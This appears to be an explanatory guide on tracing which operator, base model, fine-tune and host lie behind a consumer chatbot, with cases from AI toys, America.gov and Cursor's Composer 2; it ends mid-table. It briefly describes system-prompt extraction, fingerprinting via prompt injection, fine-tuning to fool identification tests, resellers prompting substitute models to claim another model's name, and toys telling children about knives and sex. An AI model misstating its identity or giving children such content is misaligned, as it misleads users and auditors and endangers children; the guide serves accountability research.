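# How to Identify the Model, Fine-Tune and Operator Behind a Consumer Chatbot

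## What stands between a brand name and a model

A consumer chatbot is an app or website where people exchange messages with a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it is given. The company whose name is on the chatbot often did not train the model. Some companies rent access to a model from its developer, and others download a published one. Either way, they can change it with further training and hidden instructions until its replies give little sign of its origin. A user who asks the chatbot what model it runs on may get a brand name, a refusal or a wrong answer.

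A product's base model is the trained model it starts from. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it responds. Further training changes the weights, and the changed version is called a fine-tune. Some companies disclose which model they use. According to *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), those that don't often have ordinary commercial reasons: they want to be free to upgrade, and naming the model invites attacks designed for it. Not disclosing the model can also hide a breach of licence, such as selling a service built on a model whose licence forbids commercial use.

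### The path of one message

A fictional company, Larkfield, sells a subscription companion app called Wren, which it markets as a friend with a good memory. A user types, "What was my sister's name again?"

The app sends the text to Larkfield's server. Larkfield is the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public and controls its configuration. The developer Anthropic uses the word in nearly the same sense in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), its statement of how its Claude models should behave. There, operators are the companies and individuals who reach Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products, and who accept responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. (The law has its own names for such roles, provider and deployer among them.)

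Larkfield's server then builds a request much longer than the user's question. Most language models retain nothing between messages, so an application has to resend the whole conversation each time, as *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Before the conversation, Larkfield adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally never sees. It names the chatbot Wren, gives it a teasing manner, forbids any talk of AI companies, and lists stored facts about the user, including that they have a sister called Ana. Larkfield also fixes the sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

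A chatbot's own account of itself is weak evidence of which model it runs on, because the system prompt can shape that account. Anthropic allows operators to give Claude a different persona. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that in the company's own apps, the prompt supplies the model's true name and its place in the product range. Lin and colleagues left questions like "What is your model version?" out of their tests because a system prompt can easily fake the reply.

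Larkfield's server may send the request straight to a host, the company whose machines run the model, or through a router, software that decides which model or host answers a given message. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a commercial router works. The router checks the customer's credential, picks an account with an upstream supplier from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage. The paper uses "routing" only for this brokering of accounts, not for choosing a model, but commercial services offer both. Because the router swaps the credentials, anyone tracing responsibility may find the router in the host's customer records and not Larkfield.

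At the host, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the short units that a model reads and a supplier bills for. The weights turn those tokens into a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Wren's weights are a fine-tune that a contractor made for Larkfield by training a published base model further on thousands of affectionate dialogues. Larkfield pays a small hosting firm to run it. Other operators leave hosting to the model's developer or to a large cloud company. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A host can also save memory by storing the weights as less precise numbers, which is called quantization, so two hosts running the same named model may give slightly different answers.

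The reply travels back the same way. OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through one endpoint (a network address that accepts messages and returns answers), and under its *Model Fallbacks* rules, each response includes the name of the model that finally answered. Larkfield receives that name and chooses whether to pass it on. The server may also filter or reword the text, and *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) points out that this removes the stylistic habits that identification tests look for. The user sees "Ana, of course!" beside a drawing of a small brown bird.

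| Layer | Who may control it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| App | The operator, or a studio working for it | Name, picture, store listing |
| Operator's server and system prompt | The operator | Only the effect on the answers |
| Router | The operator or a routing company | Usually nothing |
| Base model | The developer that trained it | Usually nothing, unless the operator names it |
| Fine-tune | The operator, a contractor, or a stranger who published it | Manner, and which subjects it takes up or avoids |
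| Host | The developer, a cloud company, a hosting firm or the operator | Usually nothing, perhaps a change in speed |

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks "Which model is this?" may want to know who operates the chatbot, which base model it uses, how someone altered that model, or whether the same model answers every time. The answers are largely independent. You can prove that the company Larkfield runs the chatbot Wren without learning which base model Wren uses. Nor does the base model identify the operator, since many unrelated companies may have built on the same one.

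Product names are a poor guide to which model is running, even when a company is open about them. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, and Fable has additional safety measures. A single conversation can also use two models. In the Claude apps, Anthropic by default re-runs certain blocked Fable requests on an Opus model within the same conversation and shows the user a notice.

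Researchers disagree about how much a model can be altered before it counts as a different one. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), a project of the French state's digital-expertise body PEReN and academic partners, treats the weights, system prompt and sampling settings together as one "instance". A change to any of them creates a new instance, because the same model may give safe answers under one configuration and toxic ones under another. Tests that developers use to catch unauthorised copies ignore such changes by design. LLMmap, a leading test of that kind, generally still identifies a model as the original after someone has edited its weights to disable its refusals. That suits a copyright owner looking for copies, but not a safety regulator, who needs to know that the refusals are gone.

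*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses a different definition. It looks for cases where customers pay for one model and receive a cheaper one, and it excludes changes of temperature because a seller who bills by the token earns nothing extra from them. Both definitions are reasonable for their purposes. If Larkfield rewrote its system prompt to turn Wren from a friend into a lover, a test based on the second definition would rightly detect no change, though a parent would consider the change large.

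Whether the same model answers every time depends first on the router. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, each request for a named model goes by default to one of several hosts, chosen at random but weighted toward those that are cheap, fast and reliable. Follow-up messages stay with one host while it holds a temporary copy of the conversation. If a host fails, OpenRouter automatically tries another, but it switches to another model only if the operator has listed alternatives in advance. A moderation refusal or a conversation that has grown too long can then trigger the switch. The example in OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and MythoMax, a model from a different developer, second. If an operator copied that arrangement, Claude would handle ordinary conversation and MythoMax would answer the messages Claude declined, which are the ones a complaint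 is likely to concern. Developers also offer ways to switch models after a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how operators can retry a declined request on another Claude model.

Zhang and colleagues put the matter in a formula. Let P be the spread of answers that the named model gives, R the spread that a substitute gives, and ε the share of messages that go to the substitute. The user then receives answers from the mixture

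Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

If ε is the share of messages that a substitute model answers, then at ε = 0 the advertised model answers everything, at ε = 1 the substitute does, and anything in between is called dilution. Detecting a substitution, estimating ε and identifying the substitute are separate tasks. A short test can miss the substitute altogether. If one message in ten goes to it at random, a tester who sends ten messages has a 35 per cent chance of never reaching it. Some products have no single model to identify. Bhardwaj and Mishra describe chains in which one model's output becomes another's input, so the final text carries traits of both.

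### Four strengths of claim

Suppose a reporter hears that Wren "is" a well-known model, X. This could mean any of four things, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The weakest is that Wren answers like X. A fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a model's behaviour or weights that helps distinguish it from other models. Testers compare Wren's fingerprint with a reference profile, which is a set of answers collected from X. A close match is a clue, but it has several possible explanations. Wren's model might be X, a sibling of X, or an unrelated model whose developer trained it on X's answers. It might also be a deliberate imitation of X. Zhang and colleagues cite a demonstration that fine-tuning can teach a weaker model to fool fingerprint tests.

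The claim that Wren shares a tokenizer with X is about a component, so a match is harder to produce by imitation. Different tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and those numbers can appear in bills and usage records. But whole families of models share one tokenizer, and a developer may adopt a published one for a model trained from scratch, so a match narrows the field to a family at best. A mismatch is stronger evidence, because a model's weights are fitted to its own list of tokens, but a tester has to be sure the counts are accurate. Lin and colleagues warn that an intermediary can bill for tokens that no model processed.

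The claim that Wren runs X's weights means that the weights on the host's machines are X's, possibly stored at lower precision. Wren's persona and system prompt don't affect whether this is true. The claim is false whichever model X is, because the contractor's training changed the weights.

Wren's weights may still descend from X's, meaning that someone started from X and kept training. To establish this lineage, the evidence must show a relationship that survived the training and rule out that X came from Wren's model or that both came from a third. Answers alone can point towards a parent. Li and colleagues took two fine-tunes of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ran each under six sampling settings and compared the answers with those of 27 candidate models. The true parent ranked first in 8 of the 12 runs and among the top five in 11. Such a ranking is useful for choosing where to look, but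 resemblance alone cannot show whether one model descends from the other or both share a parent.

### What a tester can get at

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so anyone with a Wren subscription can run one. Weight-based evidence, which researchers call white-box, requires a copy of the model's weights. An intermediate case is a service that also reveals the probability of each token. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) takes its fingerprint directly from those probabilities when they are available. Otherwise, it sends the same prompt many times and counts how often each first word appears.

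A model's weights are better evidence of its identity than its answers are. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that the parameters stay fixed, while the answers vary by chance. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) adds that paraphrasing the output can defeat a behavioural signature. A long system prompt may also shape the answer more than the tester's question does. If Larkfield hands over a file of weights, an expert can establish what is in it, but would need server records to show that the service used that file to answer the user on the evening in question.

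The form of the test matters as much as the access. Closed-set identification always picks the best match from a fixed list of known models, so if Wren's base model is missing from the list, the test will name a wrong one. Verification tests whether the system runs one named model, so "no" is a possible result. A tester can also add a "none of these" option to a list, as Li and colleagues do by accepting the top candidate only when it leads the runner-up by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more models that aren't on the list, but also more correct matches.

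Identifying a configuration is much harder when it may not be on the list of candidates. Across 237 configurations of 25 models, Richardeau and colleagues named the right configuration 77 per cent of the time from 32 queries when every configuration was on the list. When they left a tenth of them off, their method flagged only 41 per cent of the unlisted cases as unknown, and only 23 per cent of its flags were correct. Most of the confusion was between settings of the same model, so the base model is much easier to identify than the exact configuration, provided it is on the list, which is not assured for an obscure companion app.

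How much of this a person needs to know depends on what they plan to do with the answer. A regulator needs to know which company to hold responsible and whether the product on sale is the one somebody assessed. Richardeau and colleagues imagine an authority that audits a configuration once, keeps its fingerprint and later checks products against it. For that check, identifying the base model is not enough if the system prompt is unknown. A journalist needs a claim they can defend if the company denies it, and "Wren's answers resembled X's more than those of 26 other models" is easier to defend than "Wren runs on X". A researcher who reports that Wren encourages self-harm has to say which weights, prompt and settings produced the result, and on what date, so that others can try to repeat it. If the messages went through a router, the researcher also has to know whether they all reached the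 same model.

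## Finding the company that runs the chatbot

An investigator can usually look for the operator without any technical skill, by collecting the names a company gives its customers and comparing them with records the company doesn't control. Dated copies of every page consulted are worth keeping, because companies rewrite their pages without notice.

### From the store listing to the register

An app's store listing names a seller, the person or company that holds the developer account. For Wren, the seller might be Larkfield or a studio that publishes apps for dozens of clients. Either way, the seller has agreed to the store's terms, and the store can contact them.

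On marketplaces for physical goods, the seller may be only a retailer rather than the company that runs the chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) summarises a case from *The Guardian* in which Amazon removed a talking plush bunny that connected to ChatGPT. According to the British group Alliance 4 Children, the toy was back 48 hours later under a different retailer. Amazon then removed the second listing. Anyone who had recorded only the first seller's name would have lost track of the product. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reported that brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys there, although the campaign group Fairplay complained that it was unclear how approval would work.

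The terms of service are a contract, so they should name the company the user is contracting with, usually with an address and the law that applies. This is good evidence of who owes the user the service, since the company would rely on the terms in a dispute. But small operators often copy their terms from a template, and some name only the brand. Large groups may use a different company for each country.

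European Union law requires a privacy policy to name the controller, the company that decides why and how personal data is used. For a chatbot, that is normally the operator. But policies easily become outdated. If Larkfield had bought Wren from another company last spring, Wren's policy might still name the previous owner.

Some privacy policies include or link to a list of data processors, the outside firms that handle data for the operator. This list is often the first document to mention an AI company. If Larkfield lists OpenAI, users' data may go to OpenAI, but that doesn't necessarily mean an OpenAI model writes Wren's replies. OpenAI might only transcribe speech or screen messages for abuse. It might also be a backup that Larkfield has never used, or a leftover from an earlier version of the app. Nor does a company's absence from the list rule it out. If Larkfield rented Claude through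 Amazon, the list might mention only Amazon.

Once the investigator has a legal name, a company register can confirm that the company exists, when it was formed and its registered address. Many registers also name the directors. Britain's identifies the people who control a company, while Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, publishes no list of owners. A genuine entry may still lead to a shell company, which has no staff and exists only to hold a contract or a store account. Signs of a shell include accounts that report no employees and an address shared with thousands of other companies. If the company is a shell, the real operator is whoever directs it, and the register may not show who that is.

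Domain records once named the owner of most websites, but many registrars now hide those details. In China, websites hosted on the mainland need an Internet Content Provider (ICP) filing, and anyone can look up its number to find the person or organisation responsible. (China also publishes separate lists of AI services.)

A small purchase may reveal more than the domain does. The receipt and card statement name whoever took the money, and a bank or payment company has normally checked their identity. But a subscription bought inside an app will show Apple or Google as the payee, and some websites sell through a "merchant of record", a firm that takes payments for many sellers and puts its own name on the statement.

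Procurement documents exist only if a public body, such as a school district or a health service, has bought the product. They are useful because public buyers ask questions that consumers can't, including which company supplies the model and where the data goes. A signed contract proves what the seller promised that buyer on that date, but the consumer version may run on a different model, and the seller may be a local distributor.

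### Operators who stay out of the registers

This search may end abruptly if the operator, or a supplier further up the chain, buys access from an unofficial reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied 17 of these services, which they call shadow APIs. The services sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't offer them. To find them, the researchers checked the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model over the internet, 21 called at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those resellers' addresses, adding new ones and repeating the search until they found no more. The 17 services appeared in 187 research papers. The sample would miss resellers that academics don't use.

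The paper separates these services from documented channels by seven criteria.

| Criterion | Documented channel | Unofficial reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the model's developer | Published | Not published |
| Access credential | The customer's own | The reseller's |
| Legal entity | A company that anyone can verify | Typically an individual |
| Registration number | In a business or ICP register | Rarely disclosed |
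| Legal documents | Terms, service agreement and privacy policy | Often absent |
| Regions served | Only those the developer authorises | Includes restricted regions |
| Payment | Company invoice | To an individual, often through Alipay or WeChat |

The researchers classed a service as a shadow API only if it sold access using its own credentials or credits and did not publish its route to the developer. They excluded OpenRouter because it discloses its routing, and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI because it is a publicly documented way to buy access to OpenAI's models.

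Between September and December 2025, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked who ran 17 services. To have a "transparent identity", an operator had to provide a legal name, a registration number that others can check, and terms of service or a privacy policy. At least one outside source, such as a business register or the payee's name on a payment, also had to confirm the details. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration, through an ICP filing.

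The paper's full table of checks slightly complicates that count, because it lists a second service that takes payment as a company and appears in a business register. But neither company fully meets the researchers' definition, since the table records no legal documents for the first and no registration number for the second. Two of the services run by individuals publish both terms and a privacy policy without disclosing a legal entity, so these pages are weak evidence that one exists. The payee may also not be the one in charge. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university deployed one of the services that the table lists under an individual.

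Even a registered company may not be selling what it advertises. In the paper's model tests, half of the eight models offered by the reseller with the ICP filing appeared to be different from the ones advertised. Registration does at least give customers someone to pursue. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, and a customer of an anonymous service would have had little more than a payment record.

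### From a teddy bear to a laboratory

Talking toys are a useful test of whether public evidence can identify the model's developer as well as the operator. Several toymakers have named a supplier, and reporters have asked the supplier whether the claim was true. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four of these toys on behalf of the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. Three worked well enough to test: FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Curio's stuffed rocket Grok and a wheeled robot called Miko 3. The fourth, Robot MINI, which came with a claim that it used ChatGPT, couldn't stay connected to the internet.

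Kumma was the easiest to trace. It came with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model, and owners could choose others on a web page. With GPT-4o, the bear told researchers where to find knives and pills. In longer conversations it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up role-play between teachers and students. PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, confirmed that the company had withdrawn the bear. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying, "We suspended this developer".

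OpenAI's statement confirms that FoloToy was using OpenAI's services in mid-November 2025. The earlier evidence had all come from FoloToy's side, and a toymaker has a commercial reason to claim a famous supplier, while OpenAI had no such reason to claim a customer whose bear talked about bondage. The evidence for the exact model, GPT-4o, is still FoloToy's own default setting.

By December, FoloToy and OpenAI were giving conflicting accounts. Wang told NBC News that FoloToy's toys now ran partly on GPT-5, according to an extract in *AI toys for kids* (2025), but OpenAI told the same reporters that FoloToy was still banned. FoloToy may have been buying GPT-5 through an intermediary or using an account OpenAI hadn't noticed, or Wang's claim may have been wrong. Futurism later judged that OpenAI did not appear to be enforcing the ban strongly. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off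 inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). This doesn't show that FoloToy had changed the model, because a stricter system prompt or a filter could have had the same effect.

The packaging and manual for the Chinese-made Alilo Smart AI Bunny said that the toy used ChatGPT, and its advertising specified GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told NBC News that Alilo was not a customer. According to an Ars Technica article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI also said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no activity from Alilo's domain and was investigating.

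That denial is strong evidence against a direct account in Alilo's name, but much weaker evidence about which model the toy uses, because a contractor could have opened an account under its own domain or Alilo could have bought access from a reseller. The claim on the box could also be false. No public document establishes which model the toy uses, so Landymore, in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, was right to write only that it "purports" to run on GPT-4o mini. The bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in PIRG's 2026 tests, and Alilo is responsible for them as the company selling the toy, whichever model produced them.

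A list of data recipients may reveal little about which model a chatbot uses, as Curio's toy rocket shows. The toy is called Grok but has no connection with xAI's model of the same name. PIRG found that the toy's fine print listed possible recipients of a child's information, which it called "operators". The list included OpenAI and Perplexity but named no models. Curio refused to tell NBC News which model it used, and OpenAI said that Curio was not a customer. The policy may have been out of date, or Curio may have reached OpenAI's models through another company.

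A refusal like Curio's may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's terms bar customers from announcing that a product uses its technology unless they get written permission each time. A toymaker that follows the terms may therefore have to stay silent, even though one with no contract can print "ChatGPT" on the box until someone objects.

Three sources give different accounts of the models Miko uses. PIRG found the term "GPT" on the company's website in a description of the Miko Mini, a smaller robot than the one PIRG tested. A case study on Google's website seemed to imply that Gemini helped provide the guardrails for Miko's products. Engineers from Miko's parent company, however, told WSB-TV that the Mini's model was designed from scratch and not adapted from a general-purpose model like ChatGPT. These accounts may be compatible, because "GPT" is also a generic term for a type of language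 model, and a company can use one model to write replies and another to check them. But only the engineers have addressed the question directly, and nobody outside the company has confirmed their answer.

### What public records cannot show

None of these records can establish which model answered on a given day. In PIRG's tests of Kumma, the bear had the sexual conversations while running GPT-4o. When the researchers switched it to Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, it gave them step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The bear, the manufacturer and the paperwork were the same in both cases. PIRG knew which model had answered because its researchers had noted the setting, which a parent overhearing the same conversation probably would not have done.

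Policies and processor lists cover months or years at a time and rarely give the dates when a supplier started or stopped. They also don't show how a router divides messages between models, or what the system prompt and any fine-tune contain, although either of those last two could explain why a toy discusses sex. An operator can replace the base model overnight without changing its legal name, its terms or the company that takes its payments.

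Suppliers' statements are more useful because they are dated, but they usually concern a customer's account rather than individual conversations. OpenAI's announcement shows that it cut off FoloToy in November 2025. It doesn't show which model Kumma used in a particular conversation the week before. Identifying that model would require FoloToy's server logs, if the company kept any, or a record of the bear's settings at the time.

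## Reading what the product reveals about itself

If public records don't identify the model, the product itself may still contain clues. A tester with an ordinary account can check the chatbot's description of itself, its stated knowledge cutoff, the source code of its web page, the model identifiers in its network traffic and, sometimes, its token counts. The first four are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. A chatbot generates statements about itself in the same way as any other text, whereas the host uses a model identifier to choose which model to run. Token counts are harder to rank. They are measurements, so a false model name doesn't affect them, but even a perfect match only narrows the candidates to a group of models that share a tokenizer.

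### Asking the chatbot what it is

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) measured how often a direct question works. They asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through the models' programming interfaces and sorted the 250 answers by hand.

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 12.8% |
| Only the right developer or model family | 43.6% |
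| The wrong model from the right developer | 10.4% |
| A different developer | 25.2% |

About three answers in four pointed to the right developer, but only one in twelve gave the exact model. Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax M3, accounted for all the exact answers.

Repeatedly asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't help, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. In ten attempts each, DeepSeek V4 Flash always answered "gpt-4o-mini" and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 always answered "GPT-5", both of which are OpenAI models.

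Other researchers found that models often misidentified themselves under different conditions. In *Just Ask* (2026), researchers tried to coax 41 models into revealing their system prompts, and 11 named another company as their developer, most often OpenAI. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), researchers set traps that asked AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own, to declare their model. Of 16,925 declarations from 15 models, 7,854 (46 per cent) gave the wrong name. That count includes placeholders and bare company names, but six of the ten most common false names belonged to retired models.

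An earlier result looks more encouraging. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before answering, gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four, got its family right every time. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave ten wrong answers in the later test, which suggests that one model's good record doesn't carry over to the next.

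A model may misname itself partly because most of its training text predates its release and contains little or nothing about its final name. *Know Thyself?* (2025) gives this as a reason why models fail to identify their exact versions. The developer has to add the name later, through further training or a system prompt, but a request sent through the programming interface may have no system prompt.

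The training text also contains a lot of other models' output. People post their conversations with ChatGPT online, and some developers deliberately train on answers collected from stronger models. If a model trains on enough of this text, "I am ChatGPT" can become the most likely way for it to finish a sentence about who is speaking. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which fits this explanation. *Just Ask* likewise suggests, from its own list of the names models gave, that text from prominent developers dominates fine-tuning data. Both lists are indirect evidence because they show which names came up, not what was in the training data.

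An apparently wrong answer is sometimes right about the base model. UI-TARS, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, named Alibaba Cloud as its source. *Just Ask* treats this as an oddity, but ByteDance built its UI-TARS models on Alibaba's Qwen models, so the answer may have come from Qwen and remained after ByteDance's training.

A chatbot can misidentify its own model, and an operator can dictate the name it gives with a line in the system prompt. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations. When Tian added a system prompt of the kind a dishonest reseller might use, every substitute model gave the name of the model it was replacing.

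A self-reported name is therefore most useful as a lead. If Wren once answers, despite its instructions, that Alibaba made it, the tester has a reason to add Qwen models to the list of candidates. The tester should save the whole conversation, because an earlier message may have prompted the answer.

### America.gov and the answer "I am Qwen"

A screenshot from September 2026 showed the chatbot on America.gov answering "I am Qwen". The White House had launched the site on 29 September as a single entry point to federal services. A US government chatbot running on a Chinese model would have been a serious embarrassment, especially as the FBI had that month accused Alibaba, which develops Qwen, of copying Anthropic's models.

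*America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, told CNBC that Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power the chatbot, and that Google confirmed its own role in a blog post. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) also describes Google as a technology partner. Gemini's role therefore has support from both the customer and the supplier, while the only evidence for Grok in Stan's report is Gebbia's statement.

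The screenshot is too weak to outweigh those statements. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it, or ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence and then crop out the request. Even if the answer was genuine and unprompted, models misname themselves too often for it to identify the one in use. The answer is a slightly better clue than "I am ChatGPT" would have been, because models call themselves Qwen by mistake less often. But the official statements don't rule out Qwen either. They name two suppliers, and a site that already uses two models could send some messages to a third.

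The chatbot's behaviour kept changing, so asking the same question a day later wouldn't have settled the matter. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered questions about the 2020 election on launch day, refused some users the next morning and was answering Lotz again by the time the article appeared. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the US Office of Personnel Management, suggested several harmless explanations. The questions might fall near the limit of what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides the outcome. Gemini and Grok might handle them differently, or users might have received stored answers, which can be reused for up to two hours, according to the site. Someone trying to reproduce "I am Qwen" could have got a different model, a revised system prompt or a reply generated for another user.

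### Testing how recent its information is

A chatbot's stated knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, has the same weaknesses as its other self-descriptions. The system prompt may supply the date, or a model trained on another model's answers may repeat that model's cutoff. An investigator can compare the date with the cutoffs that developers publish for many models, but even a correct date rarely singles out one model, because many have cutoffs within a few months of each other.

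Questions about dated events work better. Suppose Wren, without visibly searching the web, correctly describes a minor event of March 2026. A base model released in January 2026 can't have learned about it in its original training, so the tester can rule that model out unless Larkfield's fine-tuning, the system prompt or a hidden search tool supplied the fact. Minor, unscheduled events work best because Wren could name the winner of an election by chance.

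A wrong answer is much less informative than a correct one. Training text tends to contain little about the last few months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. The system prompt may also include an instruction to avoid the news. The method can therefore give an earliest possible date for the model's training, but not the model's name.

### Reading the page's source code

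A web page's source code is the text that a browser receives and turns into the visible page. Any desktop browser can display it. Developers sometimes leave a model's name in a menu option, a comment or the address of an endpoint. This is better evidence than a chatbot's answer about its model, because someone normally put the name there for a purpose and it doesn't vary between conversations. But code on the operator's server usually selects the model, and the browser never receives that code. A name in the page may be left over from a test or be a label that nobody updated when the model changed.

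Two weeks before America.gov opened, source code helped show that another government website was using Qwen. The US National Archives' Federal Register site, which publishes proposed regulations, offered a Qwen-powered tool for searching public comments on them. Reuters reviewed screenshots and an archived version of the site's source code. Its story, published by AsiaOne as *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), reported that the tool was available on 16 September alongside other search options. The tool disappeared the same day, around the time posts about it appeared on social media.

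The code is much stronger evidence than the America.gov screenshot because it was part of the website rather than text a model had generated, and a reporter could still examine the archived copy after the tool had gone. The tool's removal is weaker evidence. It suggests that someone took the posts seriously, but the National Archives might have removed a mislabelled tool just as quickly.

In the Reuters story, no official confirmed or denied that the Federal Register was using Qwen. The National Archives and the White House did not respond, and the FBI declined to comment, as The Jerusalem Post's *US agency used Chinese AI model as Washington warns of tech threat* also reported. The Chinese embassy called the allegations of copying "unfounded", but those allegations were about how Alibaba had built its models, not what the Federal Register was using.

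The evidence also did not settle who was running the model. Qwen's weights are public, so the National Archives could have used its own machines, hired a hosting company or sent the requests to Alibaba. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the security risk depended on whether American data had left the government's systems and reached ones that Alibaba controlled. In this case the comments were already public, so the tool was not handling secret material.

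### Model identifiers in network traffic

A browser's developer tools can show the request sent with each message and the response containing the answer. For an app, a tester can route the device's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that records the data passing through it. The request or the response may include a field with the model's name.

An app's network traffic often doesn't reveal the model. Wren's app exchanges data only with Larkfield's server, so a tester would see the model's name only if that server passed it on. Apps can also block interception by refusing to connect through a proxy they don't recognise.

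The coding tool Cursor did expose an identifier, in March 2026. On 19 March its maker released Composer 2, a model for writing software, which it described as "frontier-level" and presented as its own. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that the launch post did not mention an outside base model. Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn had sent Cursor's traffic through a local debugging proxy and found this identifier in an outgoing request:

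`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Most of this line of text is easy to interpret, and it pointed to the customer, the base model and the kind of further training. Anysphere is the company that makes Cursor. "Kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch, and "fast" matches the name of the quicker version that Cursor supplied by default. The meaning of "s515" is less clear.

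Fynn wrote that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", in a post that received 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of traffic interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Anyone checking the claim after that would have needed Fynn's record of the traffic.

The identifier alone was a strong lead but not proof, because whoever sets up a model can give it any name, as Fynn implied by telling Cursor that it could at least have renamed this one. Still, a company presenting a model as its own work has no obvious reason to give it another developer's name. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also reports that Kimi employees examined Composer 2 and found that its tokenizer matched Kimi's. A tokenizer match would have supported the link to Kimi, but only the identifier specified the version.

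Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, acknowledged the Kimi base within hours of Fynn's post. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and said the company would name the base of its next model. Moonshot replied on X that it was proud to have provided the foundation, and that Cursor had access to Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Whether the launch met the attribution terms in Kimi's licence is a separate question.

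Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. VentureBeat and eWeek report the figure as a share of compute. The Decoder reports it more narrowly as a share of "pretraining", the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. If the compute version is right, Cursor used about three times as much computation on its own training as went into the base. Nobody outside the companies has published a check of the figure.

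Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5 because Cursor started training from Kimi K2.5's weights, regardless of how much of the total compute went into the base model. The share of compute does help explain how far the two models had diverged. According to The Decoder, their benchmark results differ because of the additional training, and a tester who had only compared the two models' answers might have found them less alike than one would expect of a model and its base.

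An honest company may accidentally leave a revealing identifier in its traffic, but a dishonest intermediary can insert a false one. In Tian's study of resellers that secretly switch models, the auditor relies only on the text of the replies because the reseller can forge the accompanying data. A model name in a response is therefore good evidence of which model is in use if the company would have preferred to hide it, but poor evidence if the company is selling access to that model.

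### Comparing token counts

Token counts in usage records let a tester compare two endpoints without knowing the model name either one reports. Similar counts have helped expose services that substitute one model for another. Consumer apps seldom display these counts, so the tester needs either a developer account with the service or an app whose network responses include them.

A tester can do this by hand by sending the same texts to both endpoints and subtracting one token count from the other for each text. If both endpoints use the same tokenizer, the difference should be constant, because the only extra tokens come from fixed material such as a hidden system prompt. If they use different tokenizers, the difference will vary from text to text. The score is the share of texts that produce the most common difference.

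Suppose that Wren's responses include token counts, and a tester compares them with counts from two known models, X and Y.

| Text | Wren | X | Wren minus X | Y | Wren minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
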